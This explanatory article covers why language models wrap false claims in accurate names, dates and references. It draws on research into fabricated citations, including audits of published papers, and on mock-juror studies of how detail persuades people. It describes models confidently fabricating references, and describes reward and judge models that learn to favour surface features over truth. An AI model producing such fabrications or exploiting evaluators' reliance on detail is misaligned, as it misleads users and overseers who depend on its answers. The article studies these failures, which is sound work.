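# Why false AI answers contain convincing detail, and how human and model evaluators are misled by it

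## What does it mean for a false answer to carry convincing detail?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give false answers. The false part often appears among accurate names, dates and references. A reader who recognises an author or a journal may take that as a reason to believe the rest, and a second model grading the answer may do something similar. Whether such detail is really a sign that an answer is true is a separate question from whether evaluators treat it as one.

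Here is an invented example. Someone asks a chatbot for a study showing that background noise makes eyewitnesses forget faster, and gets this answer:

> Loftus and Palmer showed this in "Background Noise and the Fading of Eyewitness Memory", *Journal of Verbal Learning and Verbal Behavior*, 1976.

No such paper exists. Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer are real psychologists, though, and they did publish together in that journal, in 1974, on how the wording of a question changes what witnesses remember of a car crash. Split into single statements, the answer looks like this:

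| Statement | True or false |
|---|---|
| Loftus and Palmer are researchers who worked together | True |
| They studied eyewitness memory | True |
| The *Journal of Verbal Learning and Verbal Behavior* was appearing in 1976 | True |
| It published research of this kind | True |
| Loftus and Palmer published a paper with this title there in 1976 | False |
| The paper showed that noise makes eyewitnesses forget faster | False |

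Four of the six statements are true, but that score means little, because splitting the answer more finely (Loftus is a psychologist, Palmer is a psychologist) would raise the share of true statements without making the answer more useful. The central claim is the statement that answers the question, and the value of the answer depends on it. Here the person wanted a study, so the central claim is that this paper exists and reports that result. The surrounding detail is the names, dates, places, numbers and references that accompany the central claim. The same statement can be either one, depending on the question. If the person had asked who worked with Loftus in the 1970s, "Palmer" would have been the central claim, and the answer would have been right.

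References built like this one appear in published papers. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 false citations from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had accepted in 2025. One category, "Partial Attribute Corruption", includes real authors credited with papers they did not write. One citation lists nine authors who wrote a paper together in 2020 but gives the wrong title, volume, issue and page numbers. Other citations are entirely invented, including one credited to "John Smith and Jane Doe", and still others have a working link to a genuine paper by different people. A model trained on millions of references can reproduce their form without having any particular paper to cite. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes the results as nearly indistinguishable from legitimate citations until someone looks them up.

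### Fabrication and its neighbours

A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact but that has no basis in the world or in its sources, whether or not anything like intent lies behind it. These are separate failures. The Loftus and Palmer reference has no basis in the world. If a summary adds a sales figure that is missing from the original document, that figure has no basis in the source, even if it happens to be right. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scientific answers with planted errors, uses the usual terms, calling agreement with the world factuality and agreement with the source faithfulness.

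In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) decide whether a reference is fabricated with a rule that a computer can mostly apply. They search for the reference's title in four bibliographic indexes. If the title matches no paper, the reference is fabricated. If it matches a real paper but no identifier in the reference leads there, the reference is a partial match. If an identifier does lead to the same paper, the reference is verifiable. They then compare the journal, year and author list of each verifiable reference with the real record, because a reference can point to a genuine paper and still name the wrong people. By this rule the Loftus and Palmer reference is fabricated, even though its authors are real. Topaz and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine paper missing from all four indexes could count as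 fabricated.

An answer that is wrong throughout can also be a fabrication, but it is much easier to catch because any check exposes it. Someone who checks one statement at random from the table above will find nothing wrong four times out of six. The false part can be as small as one word. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an answer about ageing explains that cells sometimes copy "your RNA" incorrectly as they replicate, where the original had "DNA". The surrounding prose reads as well as it did before the change.

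A vague answer is less likely to be false than a detailed one because it commits to less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's guess to a student's bluff in a written exam, where "September 30" is the typical bluff and "Sometime in autumn" the more modest alternative. Only one date in the year is a person's birthday, while autumn covers about ninety dates. Everyone born on September 30 was born in autumn, so the exact date can never be more likely to be correct than the season, and it is more useful only if it is correct. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, with a university and a year, and every title and every year was wrong. ChatGPT's year, 2002, was off by one, so "Some time in the early 2000s" would have been true, though less impressive.

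A lie requires someone who believes a statement is false and wants another person to accept it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the United States' standards agency, similarly reserves "disinformation" for false content from an actor with explicit intent to deceive. The definition of fabrication does not include intent. The invented reference would mislead a reader just as well if a fraudster had asked for it, but the intent would then be the fraudster's. This difference matters when applying research on human liars, because they know the truth and have reasons to withhold parts of it.

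Most people call all of this "hallucination". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that researchers first used the word for text that departed from a given source, then extended it to errors about the world and even failures to follow instructions. They add that researchers have never agreed on a definition. Some require only that the falsehood look plausible, while others require that the model state it with unwarranted confidence. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and mention another definition that covers anything not grounded in the training data.

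"Confabulation" is also a clinical term, used for patients who fill gaps in memory with false stories without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) explains why some writers prefer it to "hallucination". Hallucinating suggests perception, and perhaps consciousness, which few want to attribute to a language model, and the word can stigmatise people with mental illness. NIST adopts "confabulation" as its official term and lists "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names. In practice writers use the terms interchangeably, because both describe the same output, each by analogy with a different kind of patient.

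*Confabulation* avoids the term "fabrication" because it can suggest malice, and some commenters on NIST's guide objected that "fabrication" attributes human traits to a machine. Still, Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred it, and when its definition leaves out intent, the term has the advantage of describing the text without making claims about the model's inner workings. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for an error that persists through every rewording of the question they try. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion".

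### Who judges the answers

The original evaluators were people. A company shows a rater two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Developers use records of these choices, called preference data, to rank and train models, and the choices can also come from a model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) reproduce one such record in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model gave only the name of Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that a current source was worth checking. The rater preferred the longer answer, which was also the correct one, and the record doesn't show which of those qualities decided the choice. Lambert, in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cautions that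 the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives, and that sometimes all the answers are wrong.

Human ratings are expensive, so developers use them to train a reward model: a model that learns from preference data to give answers a score, which then guides further training. The standard method, as Liu and colleagues set it out, assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

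P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A's score is one point higher, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so the reward model will learn to reward whatever features tend to go with the answers raters pick. These may be features that accompany accuracy, or they may be journal titles if raters favor answers that contain them.

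A judge model is a language model used to score or compare answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes direct assessment, where the judge gives one answer an absolute score, from pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two. In the simplest pairwise version, the judge receives only the question and both answers, without written criteria or a reference answer (a known correct answer to compare against). It therefore has to rely on the answers' wording and whatever it learned in training.

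Researchers rank models by having people or judge models choose between their answers to many questions, then counting each model's wins. Developers train a model by adjusting it to make higher-scoring answers more probable. Frick, Li and colleagues write in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that most language models are optimised this way against a judge or reward model, so a model can pick up its evaluator's habits.

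### Cue validity and cue use

In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, an observer infers something she cannot see directly from cues that she can. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. Cue validity is how well a cue tracks what the observer wants to know, which Brunswik measured as the correlation between the two. Cue use is how strongly the observer's judgment depends on the cue, which he measured as the correlation between the cue and the judgment. An observer's use of a cue can match its validity, but it doesn't have to.

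In a town where the old and the young dress alike, clothing is not a valid cue to age. A visitor who guesses ten years higher for anyone in a tweed jacket is still using clothing as a cue, and if he never looks at people's hands, he is neglecting a cue that would help.

Now replace age with truth, and clothing with detail. The cue validity of detail is how well it separates true answers from false ones. Its cue use is how strongly an evaluator's verdict depends on it, whether or not it deserves the weight. That gives four combinations:

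| | Evaluator relies on detail | Evaluator ignores detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Detail separates true from false** | Verdicts improve | Useful evidence goes to waste |
| **Detail does not separate true from false** | Specific falsehoods gain belief they have not earned | Detail does no harm, and the verdict rests on other grounds |

The lower-left cell of the table describes the error at issue, in which evaluators rely on detail that does not separate true answers from false ones. Someone who accepts the Loftus and Palmer reference because the authors and journal are real makes this error if real authors and journals appear in false references about as often as in true ones. If they appear mostly in true references, the same person has made a reasonable judgment that turned out to be wrong. The table also simplifies. Evaluators may give a lot of weight to a cue that deserves only a little,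 or the cue's validity may be negative, meaning that more detailed answers are more often false and relying on detail does worse than ignoring it.

Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give the equation that later psychologists built on the lens model. It breaks down an observer's accuracy, r, the correlation between her judgments and the facts:

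r = G × Rₑ × Rᵢ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rᵢ²))

Rₑ is how well the available cues predict the facts. Rᵢ is how consistently the observer applies her own weighting of the cues, and G is how closely her weighting agrees with the right one. C is any agreement between judgment and fact that the weighted cues do not explain, which could include knowing the answer already. If the wording of a reference contains no information about whether the paper exists, Rₑ is zero, so the first term is also zero however carefully the reader weighs the wording, and she can only judge correctly by using outside knowledge or looking the paper up.

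A cue's validity also depends on the setting. Holleman and colleagues recount Brunswik's complaint about experiments in which rats always found food behind a black door and never behind a white one. Door colour predicts food perfectly in that apparatus, but it may be useless elsewhere, and a rat that kept relying on it could miss food. Similarly, a reader who learned to trust precise references from edited journals could be misled by them in a chatbot's answer.

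Validity and use require different measurements. To measure the validity of detail, a researcher collects answers known to be true or false and compares how much detail each group contains, without involving an evaluator. To measure its use, she adds or removes specifics without changing whether the answer is true, and checks whether the evaluator's verdict changes. By itself, the second measurement can show that evaluators rely on detail, but not whether they are right to. The South African record settles neither point because the more detailed answer was also the correct one.

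## Why do language models surround false claims with accurate specifics?

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and everything already written, and adds one of the likelier tokens to the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these steps:

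P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. (The question is left out of the formula for brevity.) Developers set these probabilities in pretraining, the long first stage of training, by adjusting the model until it assigns high probability to a huge collection of existing text.

If one phrase follows another in thousands of documents, the model learns to reproduce that pattern. After "Loftus and" in a passage about eyewitnesses, "Palmer" is a very likely continuation, and after both names, so is the journal that published them. The context largely determines these details, but not whether Loftus and Palmer published a study of noise in 1976. To get that right, the model must have learned that fact from its training text, and rare facts appear in very little of that text. Even without the fact,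 the model can continue the reference, and the most likely tokens where the title belongs are those that form a plausible title.

Suppose an answer contains eight surrounding details, each right with probability 0.95, and a central claim that is right with probability 0.2. The average number of correct statements is

8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 7.8

so 7.8 of the 9 statements are correct on average, or 87%, although the central claim is wrong four times in five. If the errors are also independent of each other, all eight details are right in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of answers, and 53% of answers combine flawless details with a false central claim. Someone who checked all eight details and found them correct would have learned nothing about the ninth statement, which would still have a 20% chance of being true.

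These numbers are only an illustration, and real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, a model trained on thousands of mentions of a famous paper will tend to get both the paper and its details right.

The product formula is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any source of text. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time, and conclude that producing text word by word does not explain false answers. Their own explanation depends on which facts a model can learn.

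### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and colleagues, who published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026, prove that a model which cannot tell true statements from false ones must also write false ones. The proof concerns base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Now use the model as a classifier: count a statement as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Then

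err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model writes an error.
- **err_iiv** is how often the classifier is wrong on a test that draws half its statements from the training text and half at random from the errors. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid".
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
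- **δ** measures poor calibration. It is the gap between how much probability the model gives to the accepted statements as a group and how often they really occur in the training distribution.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The first is accepting errors. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes those errors at least a tenth of the time. The second is rejecting valid statements. If the rejected valid statements make up a tenth of real text, a well-calibrated model gives about a tenth of its probability to rejected statements too. Only a little of that, at most |V|/|E|, can go to valid statements, because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality, with a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each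 make up half the test.

A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is about 0.005. A base model that misclassifies 10% of birthday statements must therefore give wrong birthdays at a rate of at least 19.5% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would fit the training text better.

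They also prove a bound for facts with no pattern behind them. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help with the next person's. For such facts, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and sr is the singleton rate, the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once. If a fifth of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The third term allows for chance and shrinks slowly as N grows, from about 0.12 for a million examples to about 0.005 for a billion.

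The bound uses facts seen once to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. Similarly, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species she has seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be a species new to her. Alan Turing devised this estimate, which does not assume that a model forgets facts it has seen only once.

Both results are proved for an idealised case in which the training text contains no errors. The second also assumes that the right answers are random. A model could avoid errors by answering a fixed list of questions and declining the rest, but it would then be badly calibrated. Later training can teach a chatbot to decline, but many tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

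Language models can surround false claims with accurate details because some things are easier to learn than others. This is an informal argument, as the theorems give a minimum rate of error but don't prove that accurate details will surround the errors. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that appear throughout the training text, and the form of an answer is just as easy to learn. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all real dates in the requested format, but his birthday is in autumn. The false answers about his dissertation also had the right form, and ChatGPT's named the right university, Carnegie Mellon.

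### When a familiar name triggers a guess

Researchers have begun to trace what happens inside the network when a chatbot declines to answer. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining is the default. A question activates internal features that represent being unable to answer, and features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, suppress those "unable to answer" features. Researchers can make the model answer a question it would have declined, or decline one it could have answered, by directly changing the activity of these features.

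A model can recognize a name without having learned the particular fact it is asked for. In one case, Haiku credited a researcher with the wrong paper, apparently because the familiar name had suppressed its tendency to decline to answer. A famous name may therefore help trigger a false answer and also make it look credible.

Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) found a similar mechanism using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into many directions that each tend to respond to one kind of thing. Some directions responded to whether the model could recall facts about an athlete or a film. By strengthening one direction, the researchers could make a model refuse to answer questions about people it recognised. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the internal signal changed the answer.

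However, an internal signal that detects an unknown name does not always lead to a refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines questions about made-up places, such as "Capital of Norlandia?". One direction inside the model separated real names from fake ones perfectly, yet it pushed the output away from words of refusal and towards fabrication. A much stronger part of the model's activity copied the name itself, and the most likely first token was "Nor".

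Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that the models could answer from what was available and questions that they could not. Before each model wrote anything, they compared the scores of its most likely token for beginning an answer and its most likely token for beginning something like "I don't know". When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the gap between these scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable question 81% of the time. But the answering token still scored higher than the "I don't know" token on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one model to 41% for another.

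The parts of the network that promoted answering acted mostly in earlier layers, and the parts that promoted declining to answer acted later. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the later parts up to threefold, the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer fell from about 30% to 20%. Even amplifying them a thousandfold did not bring that share to zero. These measurements cover only small models and questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, not wrong answers to questions that have a known answer, such as Kalai's birthday.

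Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which people language models recognise, found that some models usually answered "unknown" for obscure names, while others always produced a confident biography. Some of those biographies contained no true fact about the person. How a developer trains a model therefore probably has a good deal of influence on whether it fabricates details about an unfamiliar name.

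### Details that follow from a false start

Once an answer contains a false statement, the model generates every later token based on text that includes it. In most of the text the model learned from, later details agree with earlier ones, so a false year can lead it to add other details that would be correct if the year were correct.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that he asked for papers on various computing topics. One of its references mixed up a well-known article by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with something that does not exist:

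| | Real article | GPT-4.1's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Generative adversarial networks | Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives |
| Journal | *Communications of the ACM* | *Communications of the ACM* |
| Year | 2020 | 2023 |
| Volume | 63 | 66 |
| Pages | 139–144 | 84–96 |

The journal numbers its volumes by year, so 66 is the correct volume for 2023. The false year came before the volume in the requested format, and the volume matches it. Another of Niimi's examples places a 2022 journal article in the 2023 NeurIPS proceedings and gives the volume as 36, which is also correct for that year. A reader who checked whether the volume matched the year would find no error.

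Two cases cannot show how common this is. Kalai and colleagues list "snowballing effects" among the causes of false answers that other researchers have proposed. The general mechanism follows from the product formula, since each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in 97.6% of cases, the score gap before the first token correctly predicted whether the full response would answer or decline, and most responses that began as an answer continued as one.

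Giving a model documents to work from can improve the details in its answer without supporting the conclusion. Suppose someone asks how old an architect was when her bridge opened. A search returns one page with the architect's name and another with the opening date, but neither gives her year of birth. A model can copy the name and date correctly, cite both pages and then state an age that neither page supports. In one of the three question sets used by Nguyen and colleagues, each question similarly needs several documents, and the researchers removed one. They measured whether models answered, but not how accurate the rest of the answer was, so the claim that true details surround the unsupported part is an inference from how such answers are built.

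In scientific papers, the same problem appears as a real source cited for a claim it does not make. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe this as more common and harder to detect than invented references, but they counted only references whose titles do not exist.

### The anatomy of a fabricated reference

References are convenient for studying fabrication because researchers can check each part of a reference separately. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) proposed references as the field's "model organism", comparable to the fruit fly in biology. They asked six models, including GPT-4, for five titles on each of 200 computing topics, then searched the web for each exact title. Four experts each agreed with the search result for at least 99 of a sample of 100 titles.

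They then asked each model, in separate sessions, who had written the papers. The models often named the right authors for real papers, but for invented titles their answers often changed from one session to the next. For the invented title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", the answer was Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. All five are real computer scientists, and Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*, so either list would look reasonable to someone who saw only one. The inconsistency led Agrawal and colleagues to conjecture that the fault may lie in how models generate text rather than in what they have learned. Later studies of models' internal signals fit this conjecture fairly well.

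Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, checked 108,000 references from nine openly available models, which worked from memory without a search tool. They compared each field with a bibliographic database and used a second model with web search for doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with the resulting labels on 93% of a sample. These are the percentages of correct fields for three of the models when the prompt asked for five references:

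| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | Every field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.0 | 39.8 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 15.4 | 33.2 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 7.7 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 26.4 | 1.1 |

Author names were the least accurate of these four fields in every model, followed by the venue (the journal or conference). Asking for more references lowered accuracy. One model got 57% of titles right when asked for five references but only 33% when asked for fifteen. Chen and colleagues suggest that models first cite the papers they remember best.

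These percentages are far below the 0.95 in the worked example, partly because they measure something stricter. If a reference credits a real scholar with a paper she did not write, the author field is wrong, even though she works in the right subject. The details of a fabricated reference are often accurate in a looser sense, because they refer to real people and journals, but they do not belong together.

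Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect errors in each field of a reference from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These worked well for all five fields they tested (the fifth was the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication). But a classifier trained on titles did little better than chance on authors, and the same was true between the other fields. In this model, at least, the fields shared no general signal for a made-up reference, which helps to explain how one reference can combine a correct title with false authors. Suppressing the small groups of neurons most associated with errors in each field improved accuracy, while suppressing random neurons did not.

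Models also seem to reproduce a paper's details more accurately when the paper appears more often in the training text. Niimi checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some wrong details, and 17 matched nothing. He used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appeared in the training text. Among the references to real papers, those to more heavily cited papers were closer to the true record, with a correlation of 0.75. In his sample, references were usually near-perfect copies of the record once a paper had around 1,250 citations.

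Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journals were rarely right until a paper had about a thousand citations. Niimi attributes this difference to people mentioning a paper's title and first author in many places but giving the full record mainly in reference lists. The errors in co-authors may be why author lists did so badly in the larger study, if one wrong co-author is enough to make the whole list count as wrong.

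The year had no relation to citation count. Niimi proposes that GPT-4.1 picks a year in which the topic was active, without recalling the paper's date. He also offers an analogy for the blending of similar papers, a network that stores several memories close together and retrieves a mixture of them. Neither idea has been tested directly, and his correlations come from one model and one academic field.

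*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that fabricated references list fewer authors on average than real ones, at 1.81 each. It also found no formal references in 3,030 responses to prompts that did not ask for any. Asking for references can therefore lead to fabrication, because the request calls for a title, authors and a year whether or not the model has learned of a suitable paper.

### Fabricated references in published papers

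Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references entered the scientific literature in 2025 alone. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and an archive of biomedical journals. Typing errors and gaps in databases had always made some references untraceable, so they counted only the increase over the rate before chatbots. This method cannot identify which individual references are invented. The increase came mainly from papers with a few untraceable references among many sound ones, so an invented reference usually appears alongside accurate references and contains accurate details itself.

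Author names in these references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match a known researcher. The researchers they did match had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. Prominent researchers appear more often in training text, which would explain why models produce their names, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the cause.

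Smaller audits have examined particular conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 that had at least one invented reference. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports 38 untraceable references in 13 of 353 papers from four conferences, and none in the same conferences' 2021 proceedings.

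Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, give the clearest account of which parts of a fabricated reference are real. They used software to pick out suspicious references from 113,588 in papers on computing education from 2021 onwards, and checked 464 by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it contained details they could show to be false. Thirty met that standard, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. Thirteen appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 had a real title with at least some false authors, and in seven of those at least one listed author was correct.

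The examples below come from that audit and from Ansari's 100 false references in NeurIPS papers:

| Title in the reference | What was real | What was false |
|---|---|---|
| Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be | Title, conference and DOI; the people named are prominent in the field | None of them wrote the paper |
| K-12 Teacher Experiences from Online Professional Development for Teaching APCSA | Title and conference | Every author, and the page numbers |
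| MuSR | Title and three of the authors | One author added and two left out; wrong conference and year |
| Efficient few-shot learning with EFL | The identifier leads to a real paper | That paper has a different title and different authors |
| EST: Event spatio-temporal transformer | The conference | No such paper appeared there |

Ansari classified 66 of the 100 references as total fabrications, which he defines as sharing nothing with any real work, and 27 as mixtures of real and false elements. The figure of 66 makes the references sound less realistic than they were, because several of his examples of total fabrications name a genuine journal or conference, as the last row of the table does. He sorted the references alone, and he acknowledges that the line between the two categories can be unclear.

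Some invented references are repeated from earlier text. Ansari traced one in a NeurIPS paper to an early version of a different paper, whose authors later corrected it. He infers that a model learned the error from its training text, but a person could also have copied the reference by hand.

Three to five experts reviewed each NeurIPS paper, but the false references still got through. Ansari suggests that reviewers relied on quick checks, such as whether the title suited the subject, the link worked and the names were familiar. He did not interview or observe any reviewers, so this is conjecture, and some of his own evidence counts against it. One published reference lists its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and its identifier as "to be updated". Nobody who read that could have found it convincing, so it seems likelier that many reviewers never looked at the references at all,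 especially in a year when NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions.

Reviewers who did look would have had difficulty identifying fabricated references. Denny and colleagues found that most suspicious references were not fabricated. Of the 828 references they examined in detail for mismatched authors, 229 were correct in the published paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. Human mistakes in real papers, such as a missing co-author, can also look much like a model's. Telling them apart often took repeated searches, which Denny and colleagues consider too much to expect of a volunteer reviewer.

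Journals also catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references through to publication and estimate that 85% of the invented references remained in the journal version.

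## Do people find an account more believable because it is detailed?

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested whether people rely on detail by varying the detail in testimony shown to mock jurors. These are usually students who read a summary of a trial and give a verdict.

### Trivial details in court

*Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988) gave mock jurors two cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. In a civil case about a car accident involving a pedestrian, how detailed each side's account was compared with the other's affected which witness jurors believed and how they divided the negligence. In a robbery and murder case, the amount of detail in the prosecution witness's testimony affected judgments of guilt. Some jurors inferred that a witness who gave more detail had a better memory of the offender.

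Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes two further experiments that Bell and Loftus published in 1989. In one, the prosecution witness described items a customer had dropped in the shop before the crime. The items had nothing to do with the crime, but describing them in detail still affected judgments of guilt.

In the other experiment, a defence witness testified that the defendant was not the culprit. Depending on the version jurors read, this witness said the culprit had dropped "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". The prosecution witness always said "a few store items". Some jurors read nothing more about the items, and for them the added detail made no statistically significant difference. Others also read that the prosecution witness, when asked, could not remember what the items were. Of these jurors, 47% voted guilty when the defence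 witness was vague, and only 6% did when the defence witness named the items.

Jurors also thought that the more detailed defence witness had a better memory for the culprit's face. They seem to have treated the detail about Milk Duds as evidence of a good memory, but only when the other witness's memory had visibly failed. Someone comparing a chatbot answer that includes a full reference with an answer of "I don't know" is in a similar position, although these jurors were judging people.

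Other researchers looked for this "trivial persuasion" and did not find it. Bell reports that he and a colleague, Jones, published four studies in 1994 on whether minor details make a witness seem more honest, and that none found a significant effect. In the master's thesis *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*, Jones (1994) varied trivial detail along with the strength of the witness's memory and the witness's confidence. Detail had no detectable effect on judgments of guilt, or on how accurate, competent or consistent the witness seemed.

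These null results are compatible with the idea that detail persuades by suggesting a good memory. A good memory need not suggest honesty, and jurors who already know how good a witness's memory is have less need to infer it from a detail such as Milk Duds. However, the same results would appear if the original effect were small or unreliable, and the studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

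Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*, found that when only one of two witnesses gave details, jurors rated that witness more highly. They had 50 students list or rate things that people typically buy in a convenience store, and used the results to write testimony about a robbery for 283 mock jurors. The two witnesses mentioned typical items, unusual items or none. Giving details raised a witness's ratings whether the items were typical or unusual, even though typical items are easier to guess and so might seem weaker evidence of a real memory.

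### Which details make a memory believable

In *Perceived memory credibility* (2024), Nadel and Simon compared kinds of detail in two experiments with 825 students in total. In the first, 532 students each read 30 short accounts of personal memories and rated every account from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability and their own confidence that it was true. The researchers averaged these ratings into a credibility score.

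Memory researchers call details internal when they belong to the remembered episode, such as when and where it happened and what the person did (for example, feeding leaves to a giraffe at a zoo event last year). External details are general facts and asides, such as mentioning a grandfather who was a pilot in the middle of a story about travelling. Accounts contained 6, 12 or 18 details of one kind, or a mixture of both kinds. The researchers kept accounts with the same level of detail similar in length as far as they could.

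Accounts with only or mostly internal details scored highest for credibility. Those with equal numbers of internal and external details, or with more external ones, came next, and accounts with only external details came last.

Adding more details did not steadily raise credibility. Among accounts with only internal details, those with 6 scored highest, followed by those with 18 and then those with 12. Among accounts with equal numbers of internal and external details, those with the middle number of details scored highest. When internal details outnumbered external ones, the number of details made no difference. Some of this unevenness may come from the stories, because there were only two for each combination of detail type and number, and their subjects differed.

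In the second experiment, 293 students read ten accounts that contained only internal details. Nadel and Simon divided these details into two kinds. Person-related details included thoughts, feelings and what other people did, and the rest described time, place, weather or surroundings. Accounts in which at least half the details were person-related scored higher than the others. Among accounts with only one kind of detail, those with six details scored higher than those with three. The first few details may help and later ones add little, but this is a guess because the two experiments used different stories.

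Most of the surrounding detail in a chatbot's answer is dates, places and references, which resemble the kinds of detail that did worst here at making an account believable. They may still make a chatbot's answer believable, because readers expect feelings and events in a personal memory but a title and a year in an answer about a scientific study.

Nadel and Simon invented all the accounts, so their results show which details people rely on but not whether relying on them leads to correct judgments. They mention a historical case in which the account could be checked. John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, impressed members of Congress with his command of detail when he testified at the Watergate hearings in the 1970s. A psychologist later compared his testimony with the White House tapes and found that Dean was right about the gist of the conversations but wrong about many specifics.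 A fabricated reference often has the opposite pattern, with accurate specifics and a false central claim.

Bastin and Geurten (2026) point out in *Interpersonal memory monitoring judgments and social attitude towards narrators* that when accounts differ in subject as well as detail, differences in ratings may be due to the subject. They wrote two versions of each of eight stories. Both versions described the same event in about the same number of words, but one gave precise times, places and descriptions where the other was vague. Each of 158 people read four precise stories and four vague ones, and rated how true, accurate and faithful each memory seemed.

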